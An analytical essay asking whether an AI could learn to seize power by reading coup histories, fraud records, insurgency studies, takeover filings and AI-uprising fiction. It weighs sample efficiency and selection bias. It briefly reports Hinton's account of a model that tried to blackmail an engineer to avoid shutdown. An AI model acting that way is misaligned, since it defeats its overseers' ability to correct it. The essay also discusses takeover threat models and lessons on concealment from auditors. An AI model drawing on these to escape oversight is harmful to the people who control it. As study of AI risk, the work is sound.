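# Can an AI learn to seize power from historical and fictional accounts?

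## Why would an AI need experience of taking power, and could reading supply it?

In an AI takeover, one or more AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back. This has never happened. Much of the debate about whether it could happen concerns what future systems would want, but a narrower question is whether they would have the skill. People who try to seize a state or a company have often spent years in an army, a party or a boardroom first, and many still fail. An AI would not have that experience.

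An AI would, however, have read a great deal about taking power. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from enormous amounts of text, including histories of coups, reporting on frauds, memoirs of insurgents and novels in which machines rise up. Most of the true accounts concern power grabs, which are attempts to gain control of a state, organisation or market by breaking or evading the rules that govern it. Hostile takeovers, in which a bidder buys a company against its managers' wishes, are similar but lawful. A learner gains vicarious experience from accounts of other people's actions and their results, without acting itself. The question is whether this can substitute for practice.

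### The no-rehearsal argument

The case for thinking that an AI would fail runs as follows.

1. Taking control from humans is a long task with many dependent steps, against opponents who notice and respond.
2. Current AI systems need a great deal of data or practice for each skill they acquire.
3. An AI cannot practise takeover openly, because a failed attempt would alert people, who could then shut the system down or change it.
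4. Nothing else makes up for the missing practice.
5. An AI's first attempt would therefore probably fail.

Different writers hold the separate claims in this argument, and some of them reject its conclusion. *Contra EY*, a reply to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes nearly the whole argument. It objects that stories of AI takeover rest on an unstated assumption that the AI would succeed without the trial and error human inventors need. The supporting examples come from engineering. The Wright brothers took four years to reach a working aeroplane, while Lockheed, with decades of earlier work to draw on, designed and built a wartime fighter in 143 days. The comparison supports the claim that novel tasks are slow, but it also suggests that reading can supply some of the needed experience, since part of what Lockheed's engineers inherited was a written record of other people's attempts.

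Yudkowsky accepts premise 3. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he considers a drastic act that developers might want a powerful AI to carry out for them, and says that nobody gets a thousand failed tries at it, because people would notice. But he draws the opposite conclusion, that a system able to perform such an act at all must have abilities that generalise far beyond its training. The dispute is therefore over whether such abilities can exist without practice.

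The idea that first attempts go wrong is usually a warning to humans. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* uses the example of the Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that stopped transmitting three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that propellant vapours had leaked past a valve during eleven months in vacuum and exploded when the engine restarted. The paper compares this to the problem of making a powerful AI safe on the first try. The no-rehearsal argument applies the same worry to an AI trying to take power.

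Joe Carlsmith's *On first critical tries in AI alignment* ties the first critical try to the moment when AIs gain a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to disempower all humans if they try. An AI with that advantage would succeed by definition. The campaign group PauseAI similarly argues in *AI takeover* that a takeover can happen only once and that the first system capable of it would probably attempt it and succeed. Both arguments assume the capability, so the sceptic's claim is that an unrehearsed system would lack it or could not know it had it.

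Premise 1 also has critics. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* (2025) predicts that humans will hand over control willingly and miss any chance to take it back, in which case skill at seizing power hardly matters. In the discussion under *The bullseye framework*, a case against AI doom, one participant argues instead that seizing power would require a single AI to outdo nearly every other agent, human and artificial, which specialisation makes very unlikely.

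There are two objections to premise 4. The first is that general ability is enough. Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures* describes a hypothetical company that trains a model on a wide range of tasks until it is a competent creative planner and can apply its understanding of the world to novel problems. Such a model would need no specific training in taking power. But the scenario assumes that training produces such planners, and whether it does is part of the dispute. The second objection is that the model has read about taking power.

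### What a model could get from text

The best-known version of the reply that reading could supply this experience comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, in CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton* (2023). Asked why people could not just switch off a malevolent system, he answered that it would manipulate them, having learned from all the novels ever written, the books of Machiavelli and "all the political connivances". He added, "they'll know all that stuff. They'll know how to do it." The second sentence does not follow from the first, but how a model learns from text may help explain what could connect them.

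Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training program compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to make that token slightly more probable. Over trillions of tokens, this produces skill with language, although nobody gives the model a dictionary, as a book excerpt in Fortune (2026) recounts. The model doesn't have to accomplish anything during pretraining. It improves by predicting what the text describes, whether that is a coup failing in a history or a plot succeeding in a thriller.

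Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers show it worked examples, train it on people's ratings of its answers, or let it attempt tasks and strengthen whatever led to a good result. This last method, reinforcement learning, is practice in the ordinary sense. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, explained in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) that a common version has the model attempt each task hundreds to thousands of times. The model must also have some chance of success at the start, or there is nothing to strengthen. Programming suits the method because software tests can check the result immediately, whereas a coup has no such test and offers few chances to try again.

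Text can give a model facts, such as who commanded which garrison. It might also give know-how, the ability to carry something out, part of which is tacit knowledge that people who have it cannot fully put into words. And it might give a disposition, a tendency to choose one kind of action over another, regardless of skill. Someone can easily have one of these without the others. A historian can know every coup of a century and be unable to lead a platoon, and a reckless officer can be disposed to seize power without the facts or the skill to do it.

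Hinton's claim about know-how is strongest for persuasion. Schwartz's *AI pioneer warns that machines are better at emotional manipulation* reports his later remark that models picked up manipulative skills "by example" from predicting the web's documents. A model that learns to continue manipulative letters has learned part of the act itself, because the letters are examples of manipulation, while a history of a coup only describes one. Even a sceptic about machine understanding can accept this. In *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, Marcus says that current systems do not really understand Machiavelli, but that "they don't have to, if they parrot the right bits of text". But the journalist Timothy B. Lee, answering readers of his newsletter Understanding AI, points out that people are easiest to persuade face to face and by someone they trust, and that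 an AI starts with no friends. Text records written persuasion better than it records persuasion that depends on personal contact and trust.

Hinton has also said that a model picked up a disposition from reading. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* quotes him on a language model that tried to blackmail the engineer who was going to turn it off. He says nobody trained it to do that; it absorbed a lot of internet text and worked out that blackmail was a good policy. This is an interpretation, and testing it would require comparing similar models trained with and without such text. Cohen and Hutter, however, argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even advanced systems that learn by imitating humans would probably not cause human extinction. But current chatbots are no longer pure imitators, because reinforcement learning has changed them.

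### The dispute over sample efficiency

Premise 2 is about sample efficiency, meaning how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Patel assumes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour. Sixteen waking hours a day for eighteen years is about 105,000 hours, or roughly 200 million words by adulthood. He estimates that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times the person's total, and a hundred trillion is 500,000 times. Patel's phrase "close to a million fold" requires about 200 trillion tokens, so it fits only the upper part of his range.

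His figures on single skills are more relevant to power grabs. He reports that teaching a model each skill takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write example solutions, grading rubrics and explanations of their reasoning. An educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred professors. If a model needs that much help to produce polished office documents, it is hard to see how it would master conspiracy from the hundreds of coups on record.

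The usual answer is that the comparison is unfair because humans start with strong prior knowledge. A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent about sixteen years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. Rachit Dubey and colleagues showed how much such knowledge matters in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018). They altered a simple platform game so that ladders, keys and monsters no longer looked like what they were, and the time players needed to finish rose from under two minutes to more than twenty. By the same reasoning, a pretrained model is no longer a beginner, and it can often learn an unfamiliar notation from one example in its prompt.

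Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI, accepts that it is unfair to compare a person's thirty hours of driving practice with a company's entire driving data, but he argues that a gap remains even when the comparison is fair. If any known general-purpose algorithm were given the equivalent of eighteen years of virtual worlds, videos and books, then thirty hours of driving with minimal instruction, he says, it still would not drive as a person does. He argues that if one could, companies would have taken that far easier approach. Defenders of the prior-knowledge view attribute part of the shortfall to the small computers that fit in a car, but they also think that some algorithmic ideas are missing.

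Patel has answers to the other common excuses. Evolution cannot have pretrained the brain in the way that developers pretrain a model, he argues, because the genome holds about three gigabytes and the largest models run to terabytes. Sight and sound add billions of tokens' worth of experience, yet people born blind or deaf are no less intelligent. The brain's size does not close the gap either, and here he relies on a formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

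L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's prediction error, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the error that remains however large N and D become. When a developer divides computing power optimally between N and D, αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. If N then grows without limit, the parameter term A/N^α vanishes, so the data term B/D^β can rise to fill its place, and D can shrink by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β) with no loss of performance. With the fitted exponents, about 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, that factor is about 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten. A tenfold reduction would still leave a 5,000-fold gap out of the original 50,000. However, the calculation extrapolates to infinite size from a curve fitted to ordinary models, and it doesn't apply to a different learning algorithm.

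The prior-knowledge answer only partly rebuts the no-rehearsal argument. It shows that broad learning beforehand can reduce the practice a new skill requires, but a teenager learning to drive still needs hours at the wheel.

### Learners that need less, and what no reader can skip

Premise 2 describes current systems, and it may not stay true. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes trained networks, which generalise badly, from learning algorithms, which generalise well. For example, a network trained on chess is poor at Go, but one algorithm can master both. Forethought argues that if AI systems become good enough at AI research, they could design an algorithm that learns from as few examples as a human needs, or fewer. It acknowledges that today's models master an idea such as the Transformer, the network design behind most of them,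 from millions of posts, tutorials and pieces of code, and could not do so from the original paper alone. Even in its optimistic forecast, the improved learner still gathers some data on each new job, though it needs less than its predecessors.

Yudkowsky goes further and expects systems much smarter than humans to learn from less evidence than humans require. He acknowledges a limit, which is that each bit of information a learner could not already predict can rule out at most half of the probability spread over its hypotheses. Twenty such bits could at best single out one hypothesis among about a million. That limit is very high, so an ideal reader might extract far more from one history than any human does. But no reader can choose between hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well. If an account omits what decided the outcome, a cleverer reader can list the possible causes and still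 not know which was at work. Yudkowsky's own example, the Go program AlphaZero, surpassed all human knowledge of the game within about a day without studying human games, but it learned by rehearsal, playing against itself on a vast scale.

Lee argues that machine-written training text can mostly only rearrange what a model's training data already contains, and that new knowledge comes from contact with the world. His example is a rocket launch, where any simulation rests on simplifying assumptions that only a real test can check. Much useful knowledge is also scattered through organisations in small pieces, some of it tacit, and a stranger asking for it would attract attention. Idle Words' talk *Superintelligence* identifies a related premise behind the idea of superintelligence, that an electronic mind could redesign itself without having to relearn everything on a human timescale, with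 human tutors and years of college.

One of Lee's readers had a good answer to the rocket example. Engineers don't test skyscraper designs by letting prototypes collapse; they rely on recorded experience and get new designs right the first time. The reader argued that past data can replace tests, and that an AI intent on harm would only need to keep its tests few enough to stay ahead of its opponents. But the skyscraper example works because steel behaves the same way from one building to the next, and a garrison or a board of directors may not behave as earlier ones did, especially if its members have read the same histories as the AI.

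### What would count as a usable lesson

A lesson from reading is usable if it raises an AI system's chance of success in a situation that its reading does not describe.

A lesson about taking power can be true without being useful. Anyone who reads about hostile takeovers learns that bidders usually pay more than the market price, but rival bidders and the target's managers know this too, so it may give the next bidder no edge. A mistaken theory can also recommend the right move. To be useful, a lesson must bear on a choice the system actually faces, the system must act on it at the right moment, and it must keep working against people who may expect it. A model that can recount a hundred coups and explain why each one failed has shown only that it knows facts. Evidence of know-how has to come from what it does in cases it has not read about, which experiments with harmless tasks can at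 least measure.

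## What does the written record of power grabs contain?

Accounts of power grabs are rarely as complete as a chess game annotated by a strong player. The record of the game shows the position before every move, the move itself and the final result, and the annotations explain which other moves looked tempting and what was wrong with them. Someone learning from an account of a power grab needs to know the situation to tell when an action would suit it, and the other options to tell a good choice from the only choice. The learner also needs enough detail about the action to carry it out, and the result to know whether to repeat it. Because long plans seldom run as intended, the account should also show how people noticed and corrected their mistakes.

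Accounts of power grabs cover coups, frauds, insurgencies, hostile takeovers and AI uprisings. Most were written to explain, prosecute, prevent or entertain, and very few were written to teach anyone how to take power.

### Coups

Political scientists keep several worldwide lists of coups, which they use to study what causes coups and what follows them. Governments are interested in this data too. The Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook 2015* (2015) names the CIA-funded Political Instability Task Force as its sponsor.

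*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an open and illegal attempt by soldiers or other members of the state's own elite to remove the chief executive. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the 1991 Soviet coup, which deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days, counts as a failure. The Cline Center at the University of Illinois keeps a much longer list, the *Coup d'État Project*. *The Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright, 2021) presents a third list, Colpus, which also records who the plotters were and whether they wanted to replace only the leader or the whole regime.

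| List | Period | Events | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne, as first published | 1950–2010 | 457 attempts | 49.7% |
| Cline Center, version 2.2.2 | 1945–early 2026 | 472 realised coups, 408 failed attempts, 281 conspiracies | 54% of realised and attempted coups; 41% if conspiracies count |
| Colpus | 1946–2021 | 582 attempts | About half |

The Colpus total comes from a reference work by the same three scholars, reviewed in Library Journal's *Historical Dictionary of Modern Coups d’État*. The success rate comes from *The Rush To Personalize*, by Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin. Powell and Thyne have kept adding to their own list, which had reached 492 attempts by October 2023, according to VOA's *By The Numbers*. Of those, 220 were in Africa, and 109 of the African attempts succeeded. On 29 August 2026 they provisionally added an attempt in Niger and announced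 substantial revisions for the following weeks, so the total will change again.

The lists cover slightly different years, but they differ mostly because their compilers define a coup differently. Powell and Thyne checked 1,259 alleged coups from fourteen earlier lists and rejected 811. In 171 cases they could find no evidence that the event had happened. In another 167 nobody had openly tried to take power, and most of these were plots or rumours. They distrust reports of plots partly because governments sometimes invent plots to justify repression. Another 153 of the rejected cases were rebel or insurgent fighting, and 52 were self-coups, in which a leader already in office seizes extra powers.

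The Cline Center counts conspiracies and self-coups. It also includes attempts against "one or more of the branches" of a national government, whereas Powell and Thyne require a challenge to the chief executive. Its totals keep growing, only partly because of new coups. Its version history lists 161 events added in the 2025 and 2026 updates, of which 113 came from checking other researchers' work, including 66 that Powell and Thyne had discarded. The Center has also reclassified a December 2022 event in Brazil from an attempted coup to a conspiracy.

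These choices affect the success rate as well as the total. Some scholars count only coups by the armed forces, which would exclude the failed 1962 attempt by Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, a civilian who could not win enough support in the army. Powell and Thyne point out that a military-only rule tends to drop failures like his and keep the cases where soldiers joined in, which makes coups look more successful than they are.

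The agreement that roughly half of coup attempts succeed is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the compilers borrow from one another. Powell and Thyne and the Cline Center both used a list in Edward Luttwak's coup handbook, the Cline Center took 47 events from Colpus, and the Center for Systemic Peace checked its list against Powell and Thyne's. The compilers are surest of the successes, since a change of ruler is hard to miss. Failures seem to need much more work. The data appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* (2017), which recodes Powell and Thyne's cases under a narrower definition, has about three pages on successful coups and about 130 on failed ones.

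A learner would find little else about any single coup in these lists. The Cline Center records 29 variables for each event, such as who started it and what became of the leader, and its 365 pages of sources come to about a third of a page per event. The Colpus scholars' dictionary is much more detailed, but its 1,506 pages still come to only about two and a half per attempt, including the plotters' biographies. Much of the underlying material is journalism. The New York Times supplies 77% of the sources that Powell and Thyne list, partly because other researchers can easily obtain it. A newspaper can report that troops moved and the president fled, but its correspondent was not present when the plotters chose between plans. Memoirs, trial transcripts and interview-based research, such as Naunihal Singh's study of coups, can recover some of the plotters' discussions in a minority of cases.

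### Machiavelli and Luttwak

Two well-known works try to draw general rules from the cases. Niccolò Machiavelli devoted a long chapter of his *Discourses on Livy*, written in the 1510s, to conspiracies. The Medici had imprisoned and tortured him on suspicion of joining one. The chapter sorts the dangers conspirators face into those before, during and after the act, and illustrates them with Roman and Italian examples. Machiavelli observes that many people have conspired and few have succeeded. He says he is writing so that rulers can protect themselves and private citizens will think harder before joining a plot.

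Luttwak's *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* (1968) is written as an instruction manual. Its central idea is that a coup differs from a revolution or a civil war because the plotters use a small but critical part of the state against the rest of it. Luttwak discusses which kinds of country are vulnerable and why, and treats seizing power as a problem of technique, whatever the plotters' politics. Later researchers, Powell and Thyne, took 84 events from the book's list of coups and rejected 20, though they stress that most of the events they excluded from earlier lists fit the definitions those lists used. For events they could find no trace of, they suggest that Luttwak may have known of them from his experience in foreign policy.

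Such books discuss options more openly than news reports do. But the author has already chosen the cases and drawn the conclusions, so a reader who sees a rule with three supporting examples can't count the cases that broke it. Both authors also wrote for people who already had a place in the society they wanted to control and could call on relatives, colleagues or fellow officers.

### Frauds

Fraud fits the idea of a power grab less closely. Traders at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, manipulated California's electricity market, evading its rules to try to control it. Bernard Madoff, who ran an investment fund that paid old clients with new clients' money, mainly wanted money. Both cases are still relevant because they involved hiding the fraud from auditors and regulators for years.

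The people who wrote these records could compel others to hand over documents and testify. After Enron's bankruptcy, a committee of its own board, a court-appointed examiner, congressional committees and criminal prosecutors all investigated. The federal energy regulator also published a large collection of employees' emails, and researchers have since used hundreds of thousands of them as a dataset. Unlike the writers of memoirs and news reports, the employees wrote before they knew how things would end. Their emails can show what they believed at the time, including what turned out to be false, and which options they were discussing.

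The most useful official account of Madoff's fraud is about the regulators he deceived. It is a long report, published in 2009 by the inspector general of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, on why the agency missed the fraud despite repeated and detailed complaints. The report records the examiners' questions, Madoff's answers and the checks they failed to make. Madoff pleaded guilty, so he never had to defend his version of events at trial, but former employees later stood trial and others testified against them.

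No worldwide count of frauds is comparable to the lists of coups. Undetected frauds leave no public record, so almost all the detailed cases end in collapse. Investigators also try to establish who knew what and who is liable, not what would have happened if the participants had chosen differently. A learner can use their files to follow a deception closely, but has very few successful ones to compare it with.

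### Insurgencies

Much of the systematic record of insurgencies comes from people who wanted to stop them. In 2010, RAND, an American research organisation that works largely for the government, published a study of the 30 insurgencies that began and ended between 1978 and 2008. It then extended the work to 71 conflicts completed since the Second World War. *Paths to victory in the Australian defence and security context* (The Strategist, 2013), written by the study's lead author, explains that one aim was to find which approaches give a government the best chance of winning.

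*Paths to Victory* (Paul, Clarke and colleagues, 2013) adds 41 conflicts to the original thirty and presents a case study of each addition. It divides each conflict into phases and traces the path to a win for the insurgents or for the government. There are far fewer of these cases than the hundreds of coups, but each has more detail. A ten-year war gives both sides many chances to change their methods, which a plotter whose coup fails within a day does not have. The phases let a reader see a government abandon a failing approach and what happened afterwards.

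Researchers who advise governments ask what the government did and what it might have done instead. They focus less on the insurgents' choices, which limits what a would-be insurgent could learn from their work. Insurgent leaders such as Mao Zedong and Che Guevara wrote accounts and manuals from the insurgents' side, but they also wanted to win recruits and defend their own record. The RAND researchers studied only completed conflicts, so they left out any movement still fighting when they chose their cases, however well it was doing.

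### Hostile takeovers

The law requires the participants in a hostile takeover to publish written disclosures. In the United States, an investor who buys more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares must usually file a public statement identifying the investor, the source of the money and any plans for the company. A bidder that makes an offer directly to shareholders must publish its terms, and the target's board must respond with a recommendation and its reasons. These documents usually include a history of the contacts between the two sides, with dates, prices and sometimes the alternatives the board considered.

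A sequence of such filings resembles the annotated chess game. A reader can see a bidder make an offer, the board refuse it, and the bidder then raise its price or withdraw. However, lawyers draft the filings knowing that opponents and judges will read them, so the stated reasons are ones the parties could defend in court and may not be the ones that decided the matter.

Researchers who have built datasets from these filings and the press coverage face the same difficulty as scholars who count coups. In *Hostility in Takeovers* (2000), G. William Schwert compared several definitions of a hostile bid. He found that most deals the press called hostile were hard to distinguish economically from friendly ones, except that the parties had bargained in public. The success rate of hostile bids therefore depends on how a researcher defines them. It also depends on whose success the researcher counts,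 because the first bidder may win, the company may stay independent, or the board may sell to a rival it prefers.

Lucian Bebchuk, John Coates and Guhan Subramanian separated these outcomes in *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards* (2002), a study of hostile bids made between 1996 and 2000. Directors on a staggered board come up for election in different years, so an outsider cannot replace a majority of them at once. Where that protection was effective, the first bidder's chance of success fell by more than half, and no bidder gained control by winning shareholder votes. The other records rarely support findings like this, which link a feature of the situation to a difference in results across many comparable cases.

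### AI uprisings

Every account of an AI uprising is invented, though the writers have had different aims. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", ends with the artificial workers destroying nearly all of humanity. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the American government gives a computer control of its nuclear weapons, and the computer uses them to impose its demands. In the film *The Terminator* (1984), a military network starts a nuclear war. Fiction writers need conflict and characters an audience can follow, but they don't need the machine's plan to be feasible, and they can skip any step that would be dull or hard to explain.

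AI safety researchers write scenarios to make an argument. Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022) describes a hypothetical company that trains a model to be a competent all-round planner. It states its assumptions first, then reasons about what the training would reward. It says far more about why such a model might turn against its developers than about how it would defeat them. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, narrates the development of AI at a fictional company in dated stages. Humans keep control in one ending, where the developers slow down, and lose it in the other, where the developers race ahead. The scenario draws on extrapolated trends, expert comments and tabletop exercises in which people played companies and governments.

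A scenario of this kind shows more of the reasoning than a novel does, and readers can dispute it step by step. They can also check some of the early forecasts in *AI 2027* against events, but they cannot check the takeover in the same way. *AI 2027* could be right about how fast AI improves and still be wrong about who would win a struggle for control.

### What each record shows

The table compares the records on the five things that a learner needs.

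| Record | Situation | Options considered | Action | Result | Mistakes corrected on the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coups: datasets and news reports | In outline | Rarely | In outline | Yes, though less reliably for failures | Rarely |
| Coups: Machiavelli and Luttwak | As general conditions | Yes, in general terms | As rules with examples | For chosen examples | Mostly as warnings |
| Frauds | In detail | Partly, in emails and testimony | In detail | Yes, almost always collapse | Yes, mainly in the concealment |
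| Insurgencies | Phase by phase | Partly, more often the government's | Yes | Yes, for completed conflicts | Yes, especially on the government's side |
| Hostile takeovers | In detail | Partly, as lawyers present them | Yes, with dates and prices | Yes | Yes, through revised offers and defences |
| AI uprisings: novels and films | Invented | Sometimes | Invented, often with gaps | Invented | When the plot needs it |
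| AI uprisings: researchers' scenarios | Invented, with stated assumptions | Often, with reasons | Invented, often in outline | Invented | Sometimes |

The historical accounts are most complete where the law made people disclose their papers or where the struggle lasted long enough for both sides to adapt. Coups usually meet neither condition, although of these cases a successful coup is the most similar to an AI takeover, which would also involve rapidly capturing a whole state. The fullest account of bids and counter-bids comes from hostile corporate takeovers, where courts enforce the rules and the loser keeps its money.

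Only the last two rows of the table have an AI as the main actor, and there the result is whatever the author decided. Historians who disagree about why a coup failed can check witnesses and documents, but a reader who doubts that the computer in *Colossus* could have held on to power has no such evidence to check.

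## How does the record mislead a reader?

Even accurate accounts can mislead a reader if the cases people wrote about differ systematically from the cases they did not. Statisticians call this selection bias. It can make a method look less effective than it is if failures are recorded more often than successes, or more effective if successes are recorded more often.

### Frauds that stay hidden

Nearly all the well-known frauds collapsed, so a reader might conclude that frauds almost always do. The size of this error depends on what share of frauds come to light, which is hard to measure because nobody can count the hidden ones directly.

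*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimated the share by studying the fall of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. When the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's other clients came under suspicion and had to find new auditors. The new auditors had strong reasons to look for anything Andersen had missed, and so did journalists and short sellers, who profit when a share price falls. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed American companies, so its former clients formed a sizeable group under unusual scrutiny, which the study compared with other companies.

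The sample contained 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. The researchers counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The scandal was unexpected, so it could not have deterred anyone from starting them. They then assumed that fraud had been equally common in both groups, and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among Andersen's former clients. Under those assumptions,

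normal detection rate = share of other companies caught ÷ share of former Andersen clients caught

If investigators caught 2% of ordinary companies and 6% of Andersen's former clients, for example, normal scrutiny would be finding one fraud in three.

The real result was close to that. Dyck and his co-authors used four measures of misconduct. The estimated detection rate was lowest, at 0.29, for frauds that auditors exposed and highest, at 0.52, for cases that led to SEC enforcement releases. Their best estimate is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45. It combines the two measures that new auditors were most likely to affect, auditor-exposed frauds and corrections to published accounts. From this they calculate that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

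The first assumption holds up fairly well. On eight measures covering 1998 to 2000, Andersen's clients were no more prone to fraud than other companies, and by 2004 to 2006 the difference in detected fraud between the groups was no longer statistically significant. The second assumption is almost certainly too strong, which makes the estimated detection rate too high. If the extra scrutiny found only 80% of the frauds among Andersen's former clients, the normal detection rate would be 0.33 × 0.8, or about 0.26. The researchers therefore treat a third as an upper bound.

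They also use the word "fraud" loosely. The companies settled the fraud lawsuits before any court ruled on intent, and most of the cases involve misleading accounts, not attempts to gain control of anything. Some hidden frauds may have ended quietly or surfaced later, so they did not necessarily succeed. Still, someone who infers from famous collapses that long deceptions always fail is relying on a minority of the cases. The estimate also doesn't describe the hidden majority. If fast-growing frauds are easier to spot, for example, readers will think fraud typically grows fast, even if they know the detection rate.

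### Lost failures and abandoned plots

For bold business ventures, the bias can be in the opposite direction. In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003), Jerker Denrell notes that the organisations anyone can observe at a given time have survived while many others disappeared, and that books and the business press concentrate on the most successful survivors. He shows that this can make risky practices look like causes of good performance even when they are unrelated to it.

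Suppose that a bold method pays 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise pays nothing, while a steady method always pays 5. The bold method's average is 3, so the steady one is better. But if every ruined venture disappears without a record, a reader sees only bold ventures that paid 10 and concludes that boldness is worth twice as much as caution. If a share r of the ruined ventures does leave a record, the bold method's apparent average is

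3 / (0.3 + 0.7r)

This equals 5 when r is 3/7. Out of 100 bold ventures, 30 succeed and 70 fail, so the two methods look equally good when 30 of the 70 failures leave a record. If fewer do, the reader prefers the worse method. Even if every account is accurate, reading more of them would make the reader more confident in the mistake.

The same thing happens with people. According to an article by Stanford GSB (2004), the business school where Denrell taught, companies promote managers who perform well and remove those who don't, so an ambitious newcomer who copies the people at the top may copy gambles that ended other people's careers. The article adds that statistical techniques could correct for the missing failures, but Denrell thinks missing data isn't the only problem, because people deceive themselves even when they know as much about a failure as about a success. A careful statistical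 learner might avoid that self-deception, but to correct for the missing failures it would still need to know r, or at least how many ventures began.

Lists of coups contain hundreds of failures, so a reader is unlikely to think that coups always work. The lists leave out plots that the participants dropped or the authorities stopped early. Muñoz Bolaños's *La V Región Militar durante el golpe de Estado del 23-F* mentions Operation Galaxia, a Spanish coup planned for November 1978 that never began. Its leader, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero, went on to storm parliament in February 1981. An unsigned paper about another Spanish uprising, planned for June 1981 but never carried out, became public only in 2026 (Catalan News, *Declassified documents reveal that 6 intelligence agents were involved in 1981 coup*, 2026).

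About half of recorded coup attempts succeed, but that rate covers only plots that led to open action. If one plot in five got that far (an invented figure, since the real one is unknown), only one plot in ten would succeed. People who abandon a plot have usually judged that it would fail or that someone would betray them. A reader would learn most about when to stop from those decisions, but they are the least likely to be recorded.

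### Force, popularity and expectations

A reader with a complete list of cases would still have to work out why some succeeded. Witnesses to a coup can see tanks and crowds, and tend to explain the result by each side's strength or popularity. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that both explanations miss the main cause.

*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), military historian Danny Orbach's review of the book, sets out the disagreement. Luttwak's handbook treats a coup much like a battle, which the more competent side should win. Singh objects that the two sides belong to the same country and want to govern it, so they avoid heavy fighting and usually give up when events turn against them. Other writers treat a coup as a violent election in which officers back the side they agree with. Singh answers that officers back the side they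 expect to win, which depends on what they expect other officers to do. Game theorists call this a coordination game.

In a hypothetical coup, ten commanders all mildly prefer the government but care most about not ending up on the losing side. If each expects the others to stay loyal, all ten stay loyal and the coup fails, but if each expects the others to join, all ten join and it succeeds. The weapons, troops and commanders' preferences are the same in both cases. A historian who recorded only those couldn't explain the difference, and might invent an explanation afterwards, because the winner looks strong and popular once people have rallied to it.

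Singh's evidence includes 300 hours of interviews with participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. He closely examined seven cases in Ghana and one in the Soviet Union. Most of the Ghanaian officers told him that their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took. They cited self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers. The 1991 Soviet case counts against the battle theory in particular. The plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but they came to doubt that their own troops would obey and called off an attack on the parliament.

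The dataset shows a strong correlation between success and a faction's ability to make its victory look inevitable. But a faction that is winning for some other reason will also find it easier to look like the winner, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds. The interviews help because they concern what officers believed at the time. In another review of the book, the analyst Mitchell Sutton notes that Singh and his associates also interviewed bystanders, so Singh did not depend entirely on people who had their own role to defend. Still, memories of a dangerous choice can change, and an officer may find it easier to say that he was protecting his men than that he wanted a dictatorship.

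Orbach accepts the general theory but thinks Singh takes it too far. The dataset starts in 1950, which leaves out the coups of interwar Europe and Japan and gives African and Latin American cases disproportionate weight. Seven of the eight detailed cases come from Ghana, so some findings may be about Ghana's army rather than coups in general.

Orbach also disputes Singh's claim that ideology doesn't matter. In the German plot of July 1944, both sides assumed that soldiers would not follow their generals against Adolf Hitler while he was alive. Once officers learned that he had survived, the plotters could no longer credibly claim support throughout the army. In Japan in February 1936, the rebels had some sympathy among senior generals but lost it when the emperor, whom the army regarded as divine, ordered them put down. Both examples fit the idea that officers act on what they expect of one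 another, but they are harder to explain without ideology, because it helped shape those expectations.

In 2016, two years after Singh's book appeared, rebels in Turkey seized a major television station, but the president reached the public through an aide's phone, crowds surrounded the tanks, and the coup failed. Singh had given civilians little weight, so a reader who had replaced the older theories with his would have made fewer mistakes about Ghana but perhaps more about Turkey.

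### What happened in Spain on 23 February 1981

Spain's failed coup of 1981, known in Spain as 23-F, is famous and well documented, but its causes remain in dispute. *Spain releases secret 1981 coup documents after 45 years* (Artiles Garcia and Iniguez De Onzono, 2026) gives the main facts. Tejero led armed members of the Civil Guard, a militarised police force, into parliament during a vote to confirm a new prime minister. They held the deputies and ministers for about eighteen hours. General Jaime Milans del Bosch sent tanks into Valencia, and General Alfonso Armada, who had served in the royal household, tried to present himself as the head of a rescue coalition. Shortly after 1 a.m., King Juan Carlos I denounced the coup on television, and it ended hours later. A court sentenced the three officers to thirty years in prison.

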